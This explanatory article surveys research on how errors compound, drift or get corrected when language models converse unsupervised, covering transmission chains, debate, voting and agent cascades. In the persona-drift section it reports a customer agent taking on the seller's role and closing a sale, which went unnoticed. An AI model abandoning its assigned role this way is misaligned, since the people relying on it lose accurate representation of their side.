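# Error accumulation and drift when language models converse with each other unsupervised

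## Conversations between language models, and how they go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, which can come from another language model. Developers now connect these programs directly, with no person reading the exchange. For example, one agent (a language model with a role, and often with memory and tools, that acts over many steps) negotiates the price of a hotel room with another, or a team of agents works on a piece of software in turn. Later messages can then build on a mistake in an earlier one. The conversation may also drift off topic, shrink to a few stock phrases, or end with a better answer than either model would have given alone. Researchers have reported all of these outcomes and disagree about which is usual.

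### How one model's output becomes another's input

A language model receives everything specific to a conversation through its context, the text it reads before it writes. From the context, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The model's next words therefore depend partly on its own earlier words, an effect researchers call self-conditioning.

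Nothing in this procedure checks whether the context is true. A model may follow a false sentence with a correction, since corrections often follow errors in its training text, or it may continue as if the sentence were true. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about which happens more often, and when.

Connecting two models takes only a short program that copies the output of one into the context of the other. There are two basic ways to do it. In a last-message loop, each model sees its instructions and the latest text, and nothing else. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, write this as

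text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i))

where text(0) comes from a person. In a whole-history loop, each model sees the original prompt and everything that anyone has written since. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, use this form, which amounts to

text(i) = LLM(prompt, text(1), text(2), …, text(i−1))

How much of the conversation each model sees affects which errors persist. When each model sees only the last message, anything one model leaves out, whether a useful detail or a mistake, is no longer available to later models. When each model sees the whole history, the original question and every earlier mistake remain in view. Because context length is limited, many working systems keep the recent messages and search a store of older ones. Any of these setups is a closed loop if the models receive no new information from outside the conversation.

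### Pairs, chains, societies and pipelines

In the simplest arrangement, two models take turns. They may be copies of one model, which makes the exchange a self-conversation, or different models with different interests. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent bargain with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and the two shared only their messages.

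A transmission chain is a line of models in which each rewrites the text received from the one before, as in the children's game of telephone. Perez and colleagues started their chains from 20 texts by human authors and ran them for 50 steps, with an instruction to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. Long chains can expose a bias too small to notice in a single reply. If a model cut every text by 2 per cent, one rewriting would look faithful, and fifty would leave about 36 per cent of the length. (Real chains need not behave so regularly; the cutting may stop once the text is short enough.)

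In a simulated society, several agents with identities and memories talk to whomever they like. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a small one for *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. Three copies of a model had names, a buffer of recent rounds and a searchable memory of older ones, and they talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic or task. The researchers repeated the experiment in AgentSociety, a framework for simulating large populations of agents.

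A pipeline is built to complete a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which specialised agents each do part of the task, such as finding evidence or verifying an answer, and pass their output to later agents. The cascades of Jamshidi and colleagues are a small example, in which up to three models in turn answer the same question and revise what came before. A pipeline may include checkpoints, where a person or a program must accept the work before it goes on. Without them, later agents receive an early agent's errors as ordinary input.

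### Four failures in one conversation

Suppose one agent plays a customer who wants an apple tree for a small garden, and another plays the plant nursery. The nursery agent recommends a Bramley and wrongly says it will fruit with no other apple tree nearby. Bramleys need pollen from other varieties. The customer agent replies that a single tree will be enough, because Bramleys pollinate themselves. A few messages later, the two have stopped discussing trees and are discussing how gardening teaches patience. Then the customer agent writes, "We can deliver on Thursday, and I'd suggest our larger pot," which only the nursery can offer. By the end, both agents are just sending versions of "What a lovely thought, thank you for sharing it."

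The claim about pollen is a factual error, meaning a claim that is false or that the source does not support. When a model invents such a claim, researchers call it a hallucination. The customer agent did not invent the claim about pollen, but it drew a practical conclusion from it, and that conclusion could remain even if someone later corrected the error.

The move from apple trees to patience is topic drift, in which the conversation leaves its starting subject or assigned task. The offer of delivery is persona drift, a model's gradual departure from the role or character it was given. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a similar real case, in which a customer agent began to write like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel agent continued without correcting it, and the sale went through.

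The thank-yous are an example of style collapse, a loss of variety in wording, tone or ideas that can go as far as verbatim repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) includes a real transcript. Two models received a line about train stations at night, drifted to coffee shops, and ended in a list: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into such a loop within 50 messages. That rate is probably a poor guide to current assistants, because both models were older base models, trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation, and a 50-token limit often cut their replies off mid-sentence.

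Each of these failures can occur without the others. Two agents can repeat a true sentence for an hour, or agree on a falsehood while staying on topic and in character, so a study that measures only one failure may miss the others.

### Checking claims, counting words, measuring distance

Researchers measure factual errors by comparing claims with references. Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into claims small enough to check singly, so that "a Bramley fruits alone and keeps until March" would become two. They match each claim to the closest entry in a list of verified facts and compute a score between 0 and 1, where higher means less support. Another language model also judges the claims, and its judgment gets more weight where the reference list offers weak evidence. This check is needed because a sentence and its denial share nearly all their words, so similarity matching can fail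 to tell them apart. The answer's score is the average over its claims.

The amplification factor is the error level at the end of an exchange divided by a stated baseline. A factor above one means that errors have grown. Jamshidi and colleagues use the error level of the first agent's answer as the baseline. In their three-agent cascades, the error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644. The scores are graded, so 0.422 does not mean that 42 per cent of the claims were false.

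The simplest way to measure style collapse is to count distinct words, either by keeping a running total for the whole conversation or by comparing neighbouring messages. Maiti and colleagues compare neighbouring messages using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of the two messages' distinct words that appear in both. An exact repeat has a distance of zero. "Thank you for sharing" and "thank you for listening" have three of their five distinct words in common, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

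Word counts ignore meaning. For that, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or longer texts in such a way that similar meanings get similar lists. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, build a toy version by counting how often "a", "computer" and "pie" occur near a given word in a few scraps of text. "Cherry" comes out as (1, 0, 1) and "strawberry" as (0, 0, 2). The standard way to compare two such lists, a and b, is the cosine distance:

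distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cherry" and "strawberry" the sum of products is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 2. The lengths are √2 and 2, so the distance is 1 − 2/2.83, or about 0.29. "Digital", at (0, 1, 0), shares no nonzero entries with "cherry", so the distance between them is 1. Real embeddings work the same way but have many more entries, which a neural network learns instead of counting neighbours. Kong and colleagues turn each block of ten rounds of conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers.

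The meaning of an embedding distance depends on which texts one compares. A small distance between neighbouring messages suggests repetition, while a large distance from the task suggests topic drift. *Stay Focused* (2025), a study of debates between models, tracks the similarity between each round's messages and the task description, but warns that a discussion can vary in meaning without reaching a worse result. Agents can also go wrong while staying close to the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes search agents that keep looking up the same topic after they have found the key fact, and they would probably seem fully on task if judged by embedding distance.

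Persona drift is harder to reduce to a formula, so Shekkizhar and colleagues gave whole conversations to another model, GPT-4o, and asked whether an agent had taken on its partner's identity, which agent, and in which message. On a sample of 150 conversations, GPT-4o agreed with human readers 91.1 per cent of the time. The rate of these lapses ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the setting. About 93 per cent of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for lapses only in those, so a company that counted only completed bookings would have missed every lapse they found.

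### More words, less meaning

A conversation's vocabulary can grow while its meaning barely changes. Across the messages "The river is calm", "The stream is peaceful" and "The brook is tranquil", the running total of distinct words rises from four to six to eight, but the content is nearly the same. A running total can never fall, and it rises even if words are chosen at random. Kong and colleagues calculated that a program drawing words at random, with the same frequencies as in the real conversations, would use 3,382 distinct words on average after 500 rounds. The real conversations used 3,572, so most of that growth is not evidence of new ideas.

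In an extreme case, Kong and colleagues raised the temperature of the model Phi-4, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, from 0 to 2. The model produced about 36 times as many distinct words, while the average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of the added vocabulary was gibberish. No one would run a working system this way, but the result shows that the two measures can move sharply in opposite directions.

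A conversation that stays close to its first message may be developing its subject or repeating itself. If a conversation about apple trees is still close to its first message after 500 rounds, the agents may have worked steadily through rootstocks, pruning and pests, or they may have reworded the same advice 500 times. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its experiments and that reminders of the goal reduced it, and it treats the levelling-off as a sign that drift is controllable. Kong and colleagues also saw a plateau, with the last 500 rounds on average only 0.192 from the first ten, but they read it as part of a collapse. Their agents had no assigned topic to stick to, so staying close to the start was hardly an achievement, but the distance alone could not show whether the conversation had collapsed.

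Two measures of breadth that do not compare passages with the start of a conversation both indicate that the conversations narrowed. The Vendi score estimates how many different meanings a sample of text contains, as a share of the sample size. For samples of ten passages, it runs from 0.1, when all ten mean the same, to 1, when all ten differ completely. It fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last third, a small drop. A separate analysis by topic, which used word counts instead of embeddings, found a larger one. It computes an effective number of topics, which is 2 for an even split between two topics and about 1.4 for a split of 90 to 10. This number fell from 2.38 in the first hundred rounds to 1.65 in the last hundred. The topic analysis is the stronger evidence, partly because it does not depend on the embeddings being right.

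To check the embedding distances, Kong and colleagues had two other language models rate 200 pairs of passages for similarity of meaning, and the ratings followed the distances closely (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72). Message length also affects the distances, which makes raw distances from different studies hard to compare. Reddit comments were 0.33 further from their discussion's opening comment than the models' messages were from theirs, but the gap shrank to between 0.21 and 0.25 after the researchers adjusted for length.

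### Drift without learning

The models' weights, the numbers inside their neural networks, stayed the same in all of these experiments except for one intervention by Kong and colleagues that trained a model for diversity. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. After a model has spent 1,000 rounds thanking its partner, only its context has changed, and clearing that context removes the effect. Retraining on the output of models does change the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. It can cause a lasting loss of variety known as model collapse. Self-play training also changes a model's weights, based on exchanges or games with copies of itself, although some papers use "self-play" for plain self-conversation.

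One view of conversations between models with fixed weights is that errors compound, because a slip enters the partner's context and makes the next slip more likely. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesises that this happens to agents that lose their roles. Another view is that exchange corrects errors, because each model gets a fresh chance to catch the previous model's mistakes. The falling scores of Jamshidi and colleagues fit this view. A third is that conversations settle into patterns, called attractors, which they tend to reach from many different starting points, whether or not what the models write is true.

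## The case that errors compound

### A tree of correct answers

The best-known argument that errors compound concerns a single model writing a single answer. LeCun (2024), a computer scientist who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, draws every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. For an answer of n tokens, this gives

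P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The probability that a run contains no errors falls exponentially with its length. If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1 per cent, a run of 100 steps comes out right about 37 per cent of the time. If e is 5 per cent, a run of 50 steps comes out right about 8 per cent of the time. On his slide, LeCun describes the problem as not fixable "without a major redesign". In earlier posts, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If the argument holds for one model, a conversation between two makes an error more likely, because it adds tokens and each of them can be wrong.

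The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely. The second is that the error rate is the same at token 10,000 as at token 10. The third is that errors are never repaired, so a text that has left the tree of correct answers never returns to it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

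The independence assumption is probably not the weak point. Even if e varies from token to token and depends on everything written so far, the chance of a clean run still shrinks exponentially as long as e never drops below some fixed value. The argument does fail without the assumption about repair, and how repair affects it depends on what counts as leaving the tree. For example, an answer might include "Bramleys fruit alone. No, that's wrong, they need a partner." If the tree of correct answers includes this text because it ends up right, then e covers only the errors that a model never fixes, and could be very small. If the tree excludes it, e is larger, but leaving the tree no longer means that the final answer is wrong.

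The same arithmetic also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, when p is its accuracy per step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps. The improvement would hardly show on a short test, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

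### Half-lives

Data on working agents fit a curve much like LeCun's. The research organisation METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran agents on the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fit fairly well with a very simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so under this model it should succeed on about a quarter of two-hour tasks. It should reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

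Ord's rate differs from LeCun's e in more than its use of minutes instead of tokens. An agent can notice a failed action and try another, so Ord's rate counts only the mistakes that the agent did not recover from. Ord took the fit of a constant failure rate as indirect evidence that agents of the time were not very good at recovering.

The fit was rough from the start. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. A constant rate implies a factor of about three. Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a curve with one more parameter, the Weibull distribution from survival analysis:

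P(success at length t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale, and k determines whether the risk per minute stays constant (k = 1), falls as the task goes on (k < 1) or rises (k > 1). Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, with the strongest models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at 0.37. These estimates persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-rate model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 6 per cent of four-hour tasks at a constant rate, but 20 per cent if k is 0.6.

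A falling risk would be awkward for the view that errors compound, since an agent that had got through the first hour would be safer in the second. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves like these cannot establish it. Suppose that at every length half the tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half a risk of 0.1 per cent. An agent would complete 47 per cent of the 60-minute tasks, nearly all of them low-risk ones. It would complete 44 per cent of the 120-minute tasks. The second hour looks almost free of danger, although the risk never changed within any task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.)

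Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a run, an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task twice as a 120-minute task once. If the risk falls during a run, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because its second hour is safer than a fresh start. In METR's data, no model's repeated runs clearly supported a falling risk. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the runs were evidence against a falling risk, while in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao's test assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. The results could also mean only that human completion time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

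*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is more favourable to LeCun's curve. Across 10,664 runs by nine models, geometric decay, the shape that (1 − e)^n produces, best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed close to perfect up to some critical length and then failed. Geometric decay was compared only with a straight line and a threshold, so the analysis could not have detected a per-step risk of error that falls gradually. A constant rate still looks like a decent first approximation, and nobody has shown that the risk falls as a run goes on.

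### When one mistake causes the next

In LeCun's formula, a mistake does not affect later ones. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the formula is too optimistic, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4 said no and offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor.

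The model gave the false factorisation despite having the knowledge to avoid it, and Zhang and colleagues think it did so to justify the "No" already in its context. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, the colleges that US senators attended, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT got 60 per cent of them wrong and GPT-4 got 83 per cent wrong, and both nearly always answered yes or no in the first token. The researchers then showed each model the false claims from its wrong answers in new sessions. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

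The error rates are a poor guide to how often these models err in general. The researchers chose questions that a model cannot work out in a single step, and every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to start with "No" would misclassify nearly all the primes. Asking the models to think step by step cut the errors to 9 per cent for ChatGPT and 4 per cent for GPT-4, but a mistake partway through the reasoning could still lead to others. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, a small sample, and about 95 per cent of them contained a claim that it rejected elsewhere.

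All of this happened within single answers. Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning over many turns, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number for each of 100 common words. On each turn it is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a steady 99 per cent accuracy on each turn, half the runs would have stayed correct until about turn 69.

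Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though the researchers scored each addition separately, so that a wrong total did not count against later turns. Long contexts can make models less accurate regardless of what is in them, so the researchers isolated the effect of earlier errors by replacing the models' previous answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone had little effect on them, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

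Reasoning helped, although increasing model size had not. Qwen3 models that write out their thinking before they answer stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models that do not write out their thinking. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

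Earlier errors can still hurt the performance of reasoning models. A model can ignore its old answers in the addition task, but a failed attempt at the problem it is solving seems much harder to ignore. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing a new one. Most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B fell from 65 to 41 per cent on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent on the same problems, but lost about 6 points on the 2025 set. Labelling the attempt as wrong in the prompt did not remove the effect.

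These drops probably overstate the usual effect, because Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that good open models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. That left 10 and 13 problems in the two AIME sets. Still, this is the experiment that most resembles an exchange between agents, since the wrong solutions often came from a different model. The researchers also had GPT-OSS-20B, one of the worst-affected models, repeatedly revise its own latest answer. Its accuracy fell with each revision, whereas a majority vote over separate answers improved.

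The effect is much weaker for plain factual questions. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and question set, with similar questions placed next to each other. On one set, three open-weight models were wrong 74 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 62 per cent after a right one. On another, the figures were 44 and 32 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps of 2 to 14 percentage points.

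Part of this gap must come from the questions. If similar questions are grouped together, the hard ones will be too, and a model will get several wrong in a row whatever it answered before. Shuffling the questions weakened the carryover, which fits both explanations. A better test, run on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept the question the same and compared cases where the previous answer was right with cases where it was wrong. The gap shrank to about 3 points. Refusals persisted far more. In the main experiment, the three open-weight models were nearly 60 points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer. A way of behaving seems to carry over more easily than a false belief, at least when one wrong answer gives no reason for the next, unlike in the conversation about the Bramley, where the second error followed from the first.

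Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. Judging by eye, they found that roughly 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld resembled it, with agents repeating an earlier mistake until the task was lost. Because the records cover only failed runs, they can't show how often agents recover from a mistake.

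### The lorry that became a small car

The clearest case of steady factual decay comes from a transmission chain. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked what share of the claims in each new version the original supported.

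In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus had received the fine, which was now in dollars. After fifty rounds, the fine had become compensation and the story included an explosion. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 because a large rock had collided with it.

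On the news stories, the average rate of factual loss was four to five times higher through Thai than through French. The worst chains went through four languages in each round, with two models taking turns at random. In those chains, only about 5 per cent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and about 4 per cent after a hundred, so most of the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

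These chains are last-message loops, so they come close to meeting LeCun's assumption that nothing repairs an error. Once the lorry has become a bus, no later model can restore it. But the loss did not always continue. When the researchers set the temperature almost to zero and translated through French, accuracy slipped for two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached wording that survived the round trip. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also reduced the loss. When models rephrased the text in English instead of translating it, the decline was steadier and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones would very likely preserve more.

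### Agents that finish anyway

The main reply to LeCun is that agents now finish tasks of many thousands of steps. Even in 2025, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 of the additions in Sinha and colleagues' task in a single turn and get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. If it made errors at a rate of 1 per cent per step and never repaired them, its chance of getting the total right would be about 3 in 10 billion. Each step takes several tokens, so an error rate of 1 per cent per token would make the chance even lower.

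For the formula to fit GPT-5's additions, e would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per step. An error rate that low is believable for sums but much less so for open-ended work, where agents make visible mistakes and go on to succeed. METR's paper compared transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that a model can also recover while reasoning. It can write down a wrong answer, detect the error and correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls. The formula assumes a constant error rate and no repair, so it cannot be right as a description of current models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) contrasts it with a model in which a text that has gone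 off track has some chance of returning at each step.

The formula still holds for errors that nobody repairs. If ten agents work in sequence and each has a 2 per cent chance of adding a mistake that no later agent catches, the final product is free of such mistakes 82 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent, each agent's rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent. Repair is especially unlikely in some settings, such as when a chain discards the original text or an agent has already sent the payment. In others, an earlier mistake stays in the context and makes the next one more likely, though this effect now seems modest for the strongest models.

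Compounding matters most when a job demands high reliability. With Ord's constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven minutes. With the Weibull curve at k = 0.6, the limit would be about 25 seconds. In Ord's comparison, METR's own curve gives a time about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, and there are too few data on very easy tasks to tell which curve is right.

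## The case that exchange corrects errors

A model that continues its own work has its earlier mistakes in its context, and these can lead to more mistakes. A second model can answer the same question without having seen them. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement shows where to check. The second model can even be a copy of the first, because chance makes their answers vary. If the model has learned a date well, its copies will usually all give that date, but if it is guessing, they may give different ones.

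### Debate between copies

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) built a procedure on this idea in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately and give their reasons. A program then adds the other copies' answers to each copy's context and asks it for an updated answer. After a few rounds the copies usually agree, and if they don't, the most common answer is typically taken as the result.

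In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems, while another made mistakes in its algebra and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, which gave 560. In the next round it also answered 595.

The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two rounds of debate. Debate raised accuracy on short arithmetic expressions from 67 per cent for a single copy to 82 per cent. Accuracy also rose from 77 to 85 per cent on school maths problems and from 64 to 71 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Later models solve nearly all such maths problems alone, so these gains are now mainly of historical interest.

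Debate sometimes produced a right answer that none of the models had started with, which a vote among their first answers could not have done. In one problem, a 200 GB file downloads at 2 GB a minute, but 40 per cent of the way through, the computer restarts for 20 minutes and the download has to start over. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT found the correct answer, 160 minutes.

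Debate also raised the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists from 66 to 74 per cent, apparently in part because copies that disagreed about a fact tended to drop it. The scoring ignored facts on which a biography gave no clear answer, so leaving out a doubtful date could improve the score.

Du and colleagues warned that the copies sometimes agreed on a wrong answer with full confidence. They thought the models were somewhat too agreeable, and found that prompts encouraging each copy to keep its own view led to longer debates and better results.

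### Voting without discussion

Some of the benefit of debate comes from having several answers. When Du and colleagues took the most common of the three first answers, with no discussion, 69 per cent of the answers were right in arithmetic and 81 per cent in school maths. Discussion therefore accounted for most of the gain in arithmetic, but the four points it added in school maths were within the margin of error for 100 problems.

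*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made the same comparison on seven sets of questions, with five copies of a small open-weight model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72 per cent correct, the best form of debate 74 per cent and a plain vote 77 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62, 70 and 72 per cent. Voting's lead with Qwen comes from the arithmetic set, where the vote got 99 per cent right and the debate 76 per cent. Without that set, voting and debate are level at about 73 per cent for Qwen, while voting stays about two points ahead for Llama. Voting also takes less computation, because each copy answers only once.

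Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent draws a ball to decide its answer, and after each round it adds a ball for every answer it has seen. Suppose that each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of the five answers in the first round will be right, so each urn gains three right balls and two wrong ones and still holds 60 per cent right balls. If p(t) is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then

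expected p(t) = p(t−1)

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A single debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average across debates does not change.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the average agent. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60 per cent, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Discussion can therefore make a group's vote less accurate even when it doesn't make the average agent less accurate, because the agents' errors are no longer independent.

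This argument assumes that agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons behind them. ChatGPT's second attempt at the download problem looks like a counterexample. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so these small models seem to have gained little from each other's reasoning.

Voting isn't always better. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different professional roles, debate beat voting on medical questions by about two points. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of ending a debate and found that voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 per cent, while requiring consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8 per cent.

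Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that stopped agents from abandoning right answers. Qwen's average rose to about 83 per cent. Enforcing this rule requires knowing the answers in advance, so it can't be used in practice, but the result shows that agents often give right answers during a debate and then abandon them. In a usable version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That version reached 76 per cent, just short of the plain vote.

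### Right answers given up

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten different groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on common-sense questions, MMLU and school maths. Compared with a vote on the models' first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on the common-sense questions. The largest fall was on MMLU, from 40 to 28 per cent, in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise, and in the group of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, accuracy changed by less than a point on every question set.

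Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This could happen even if false arguments were no more persuasive than true ones, since a group that is mostly right has more right answers to lose. It is more telling that agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues used the prompt to promise agents a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the harmful switches.

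All of these models are now small and old. In a newer test, the developer Anthropic had groups of four Claude models choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but each model also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single model with all the facts was right nearly every time.

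This is the kind of problem that discussion should help with most. Without discussion, each model would probably have voted for the worse option, so the exchange itself seems to have corrected the error in the Mythos 5 groups. The other models had the same opportunity to correct it through discussion but mostly failed to do so.

### What happens to each claim

These tests score only the final answer, but Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims through their cascades, in which each model revises what the earlier ones wrote. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B to run 500 cascades, half with two agents and half with three. The ten subjects included photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 with three agents, and only from 0.413 to 0.345 with two. But factual accuracy, the agreement between an answer's claims and verified facts,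 also fell in the three-agent cascades, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Both scores can fall together because a reviser can remove a doubtful claim without replacing it with a true one. Suppose one agent writes that the Bramley apple comes from Nottinghamshire, dates from 1809 and fruits with no other tree nearby. The next agent changes this to "The Bramley is an old English apple that may do better with a companion." The edit removes the false claim about fruiting, but it also removes the correct place and date, so the new sentence contains less that could be wrong and matches fewer of the reference facts.

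From one agent to the next, 35 per cent of the tracked claims were corrected and 19 per cent became less dubious. Another 21 per cent stayed false and 7 per cent got worse. The agents deleted 11 per cent, and they spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim in about 4 per cent of cases. Most of the change was real improvement, but some came from deleting claims rather than correcting them.

A bigger problem with the headline result is that the models must have written in the same order every time. GPT-5.3's average error score is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for all first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B's is identical to the average for all third answers. GPT-5.3 must therefore have written first in every main cascade, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Part of the fall in error scores could mean only that LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, whatever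 it has read.

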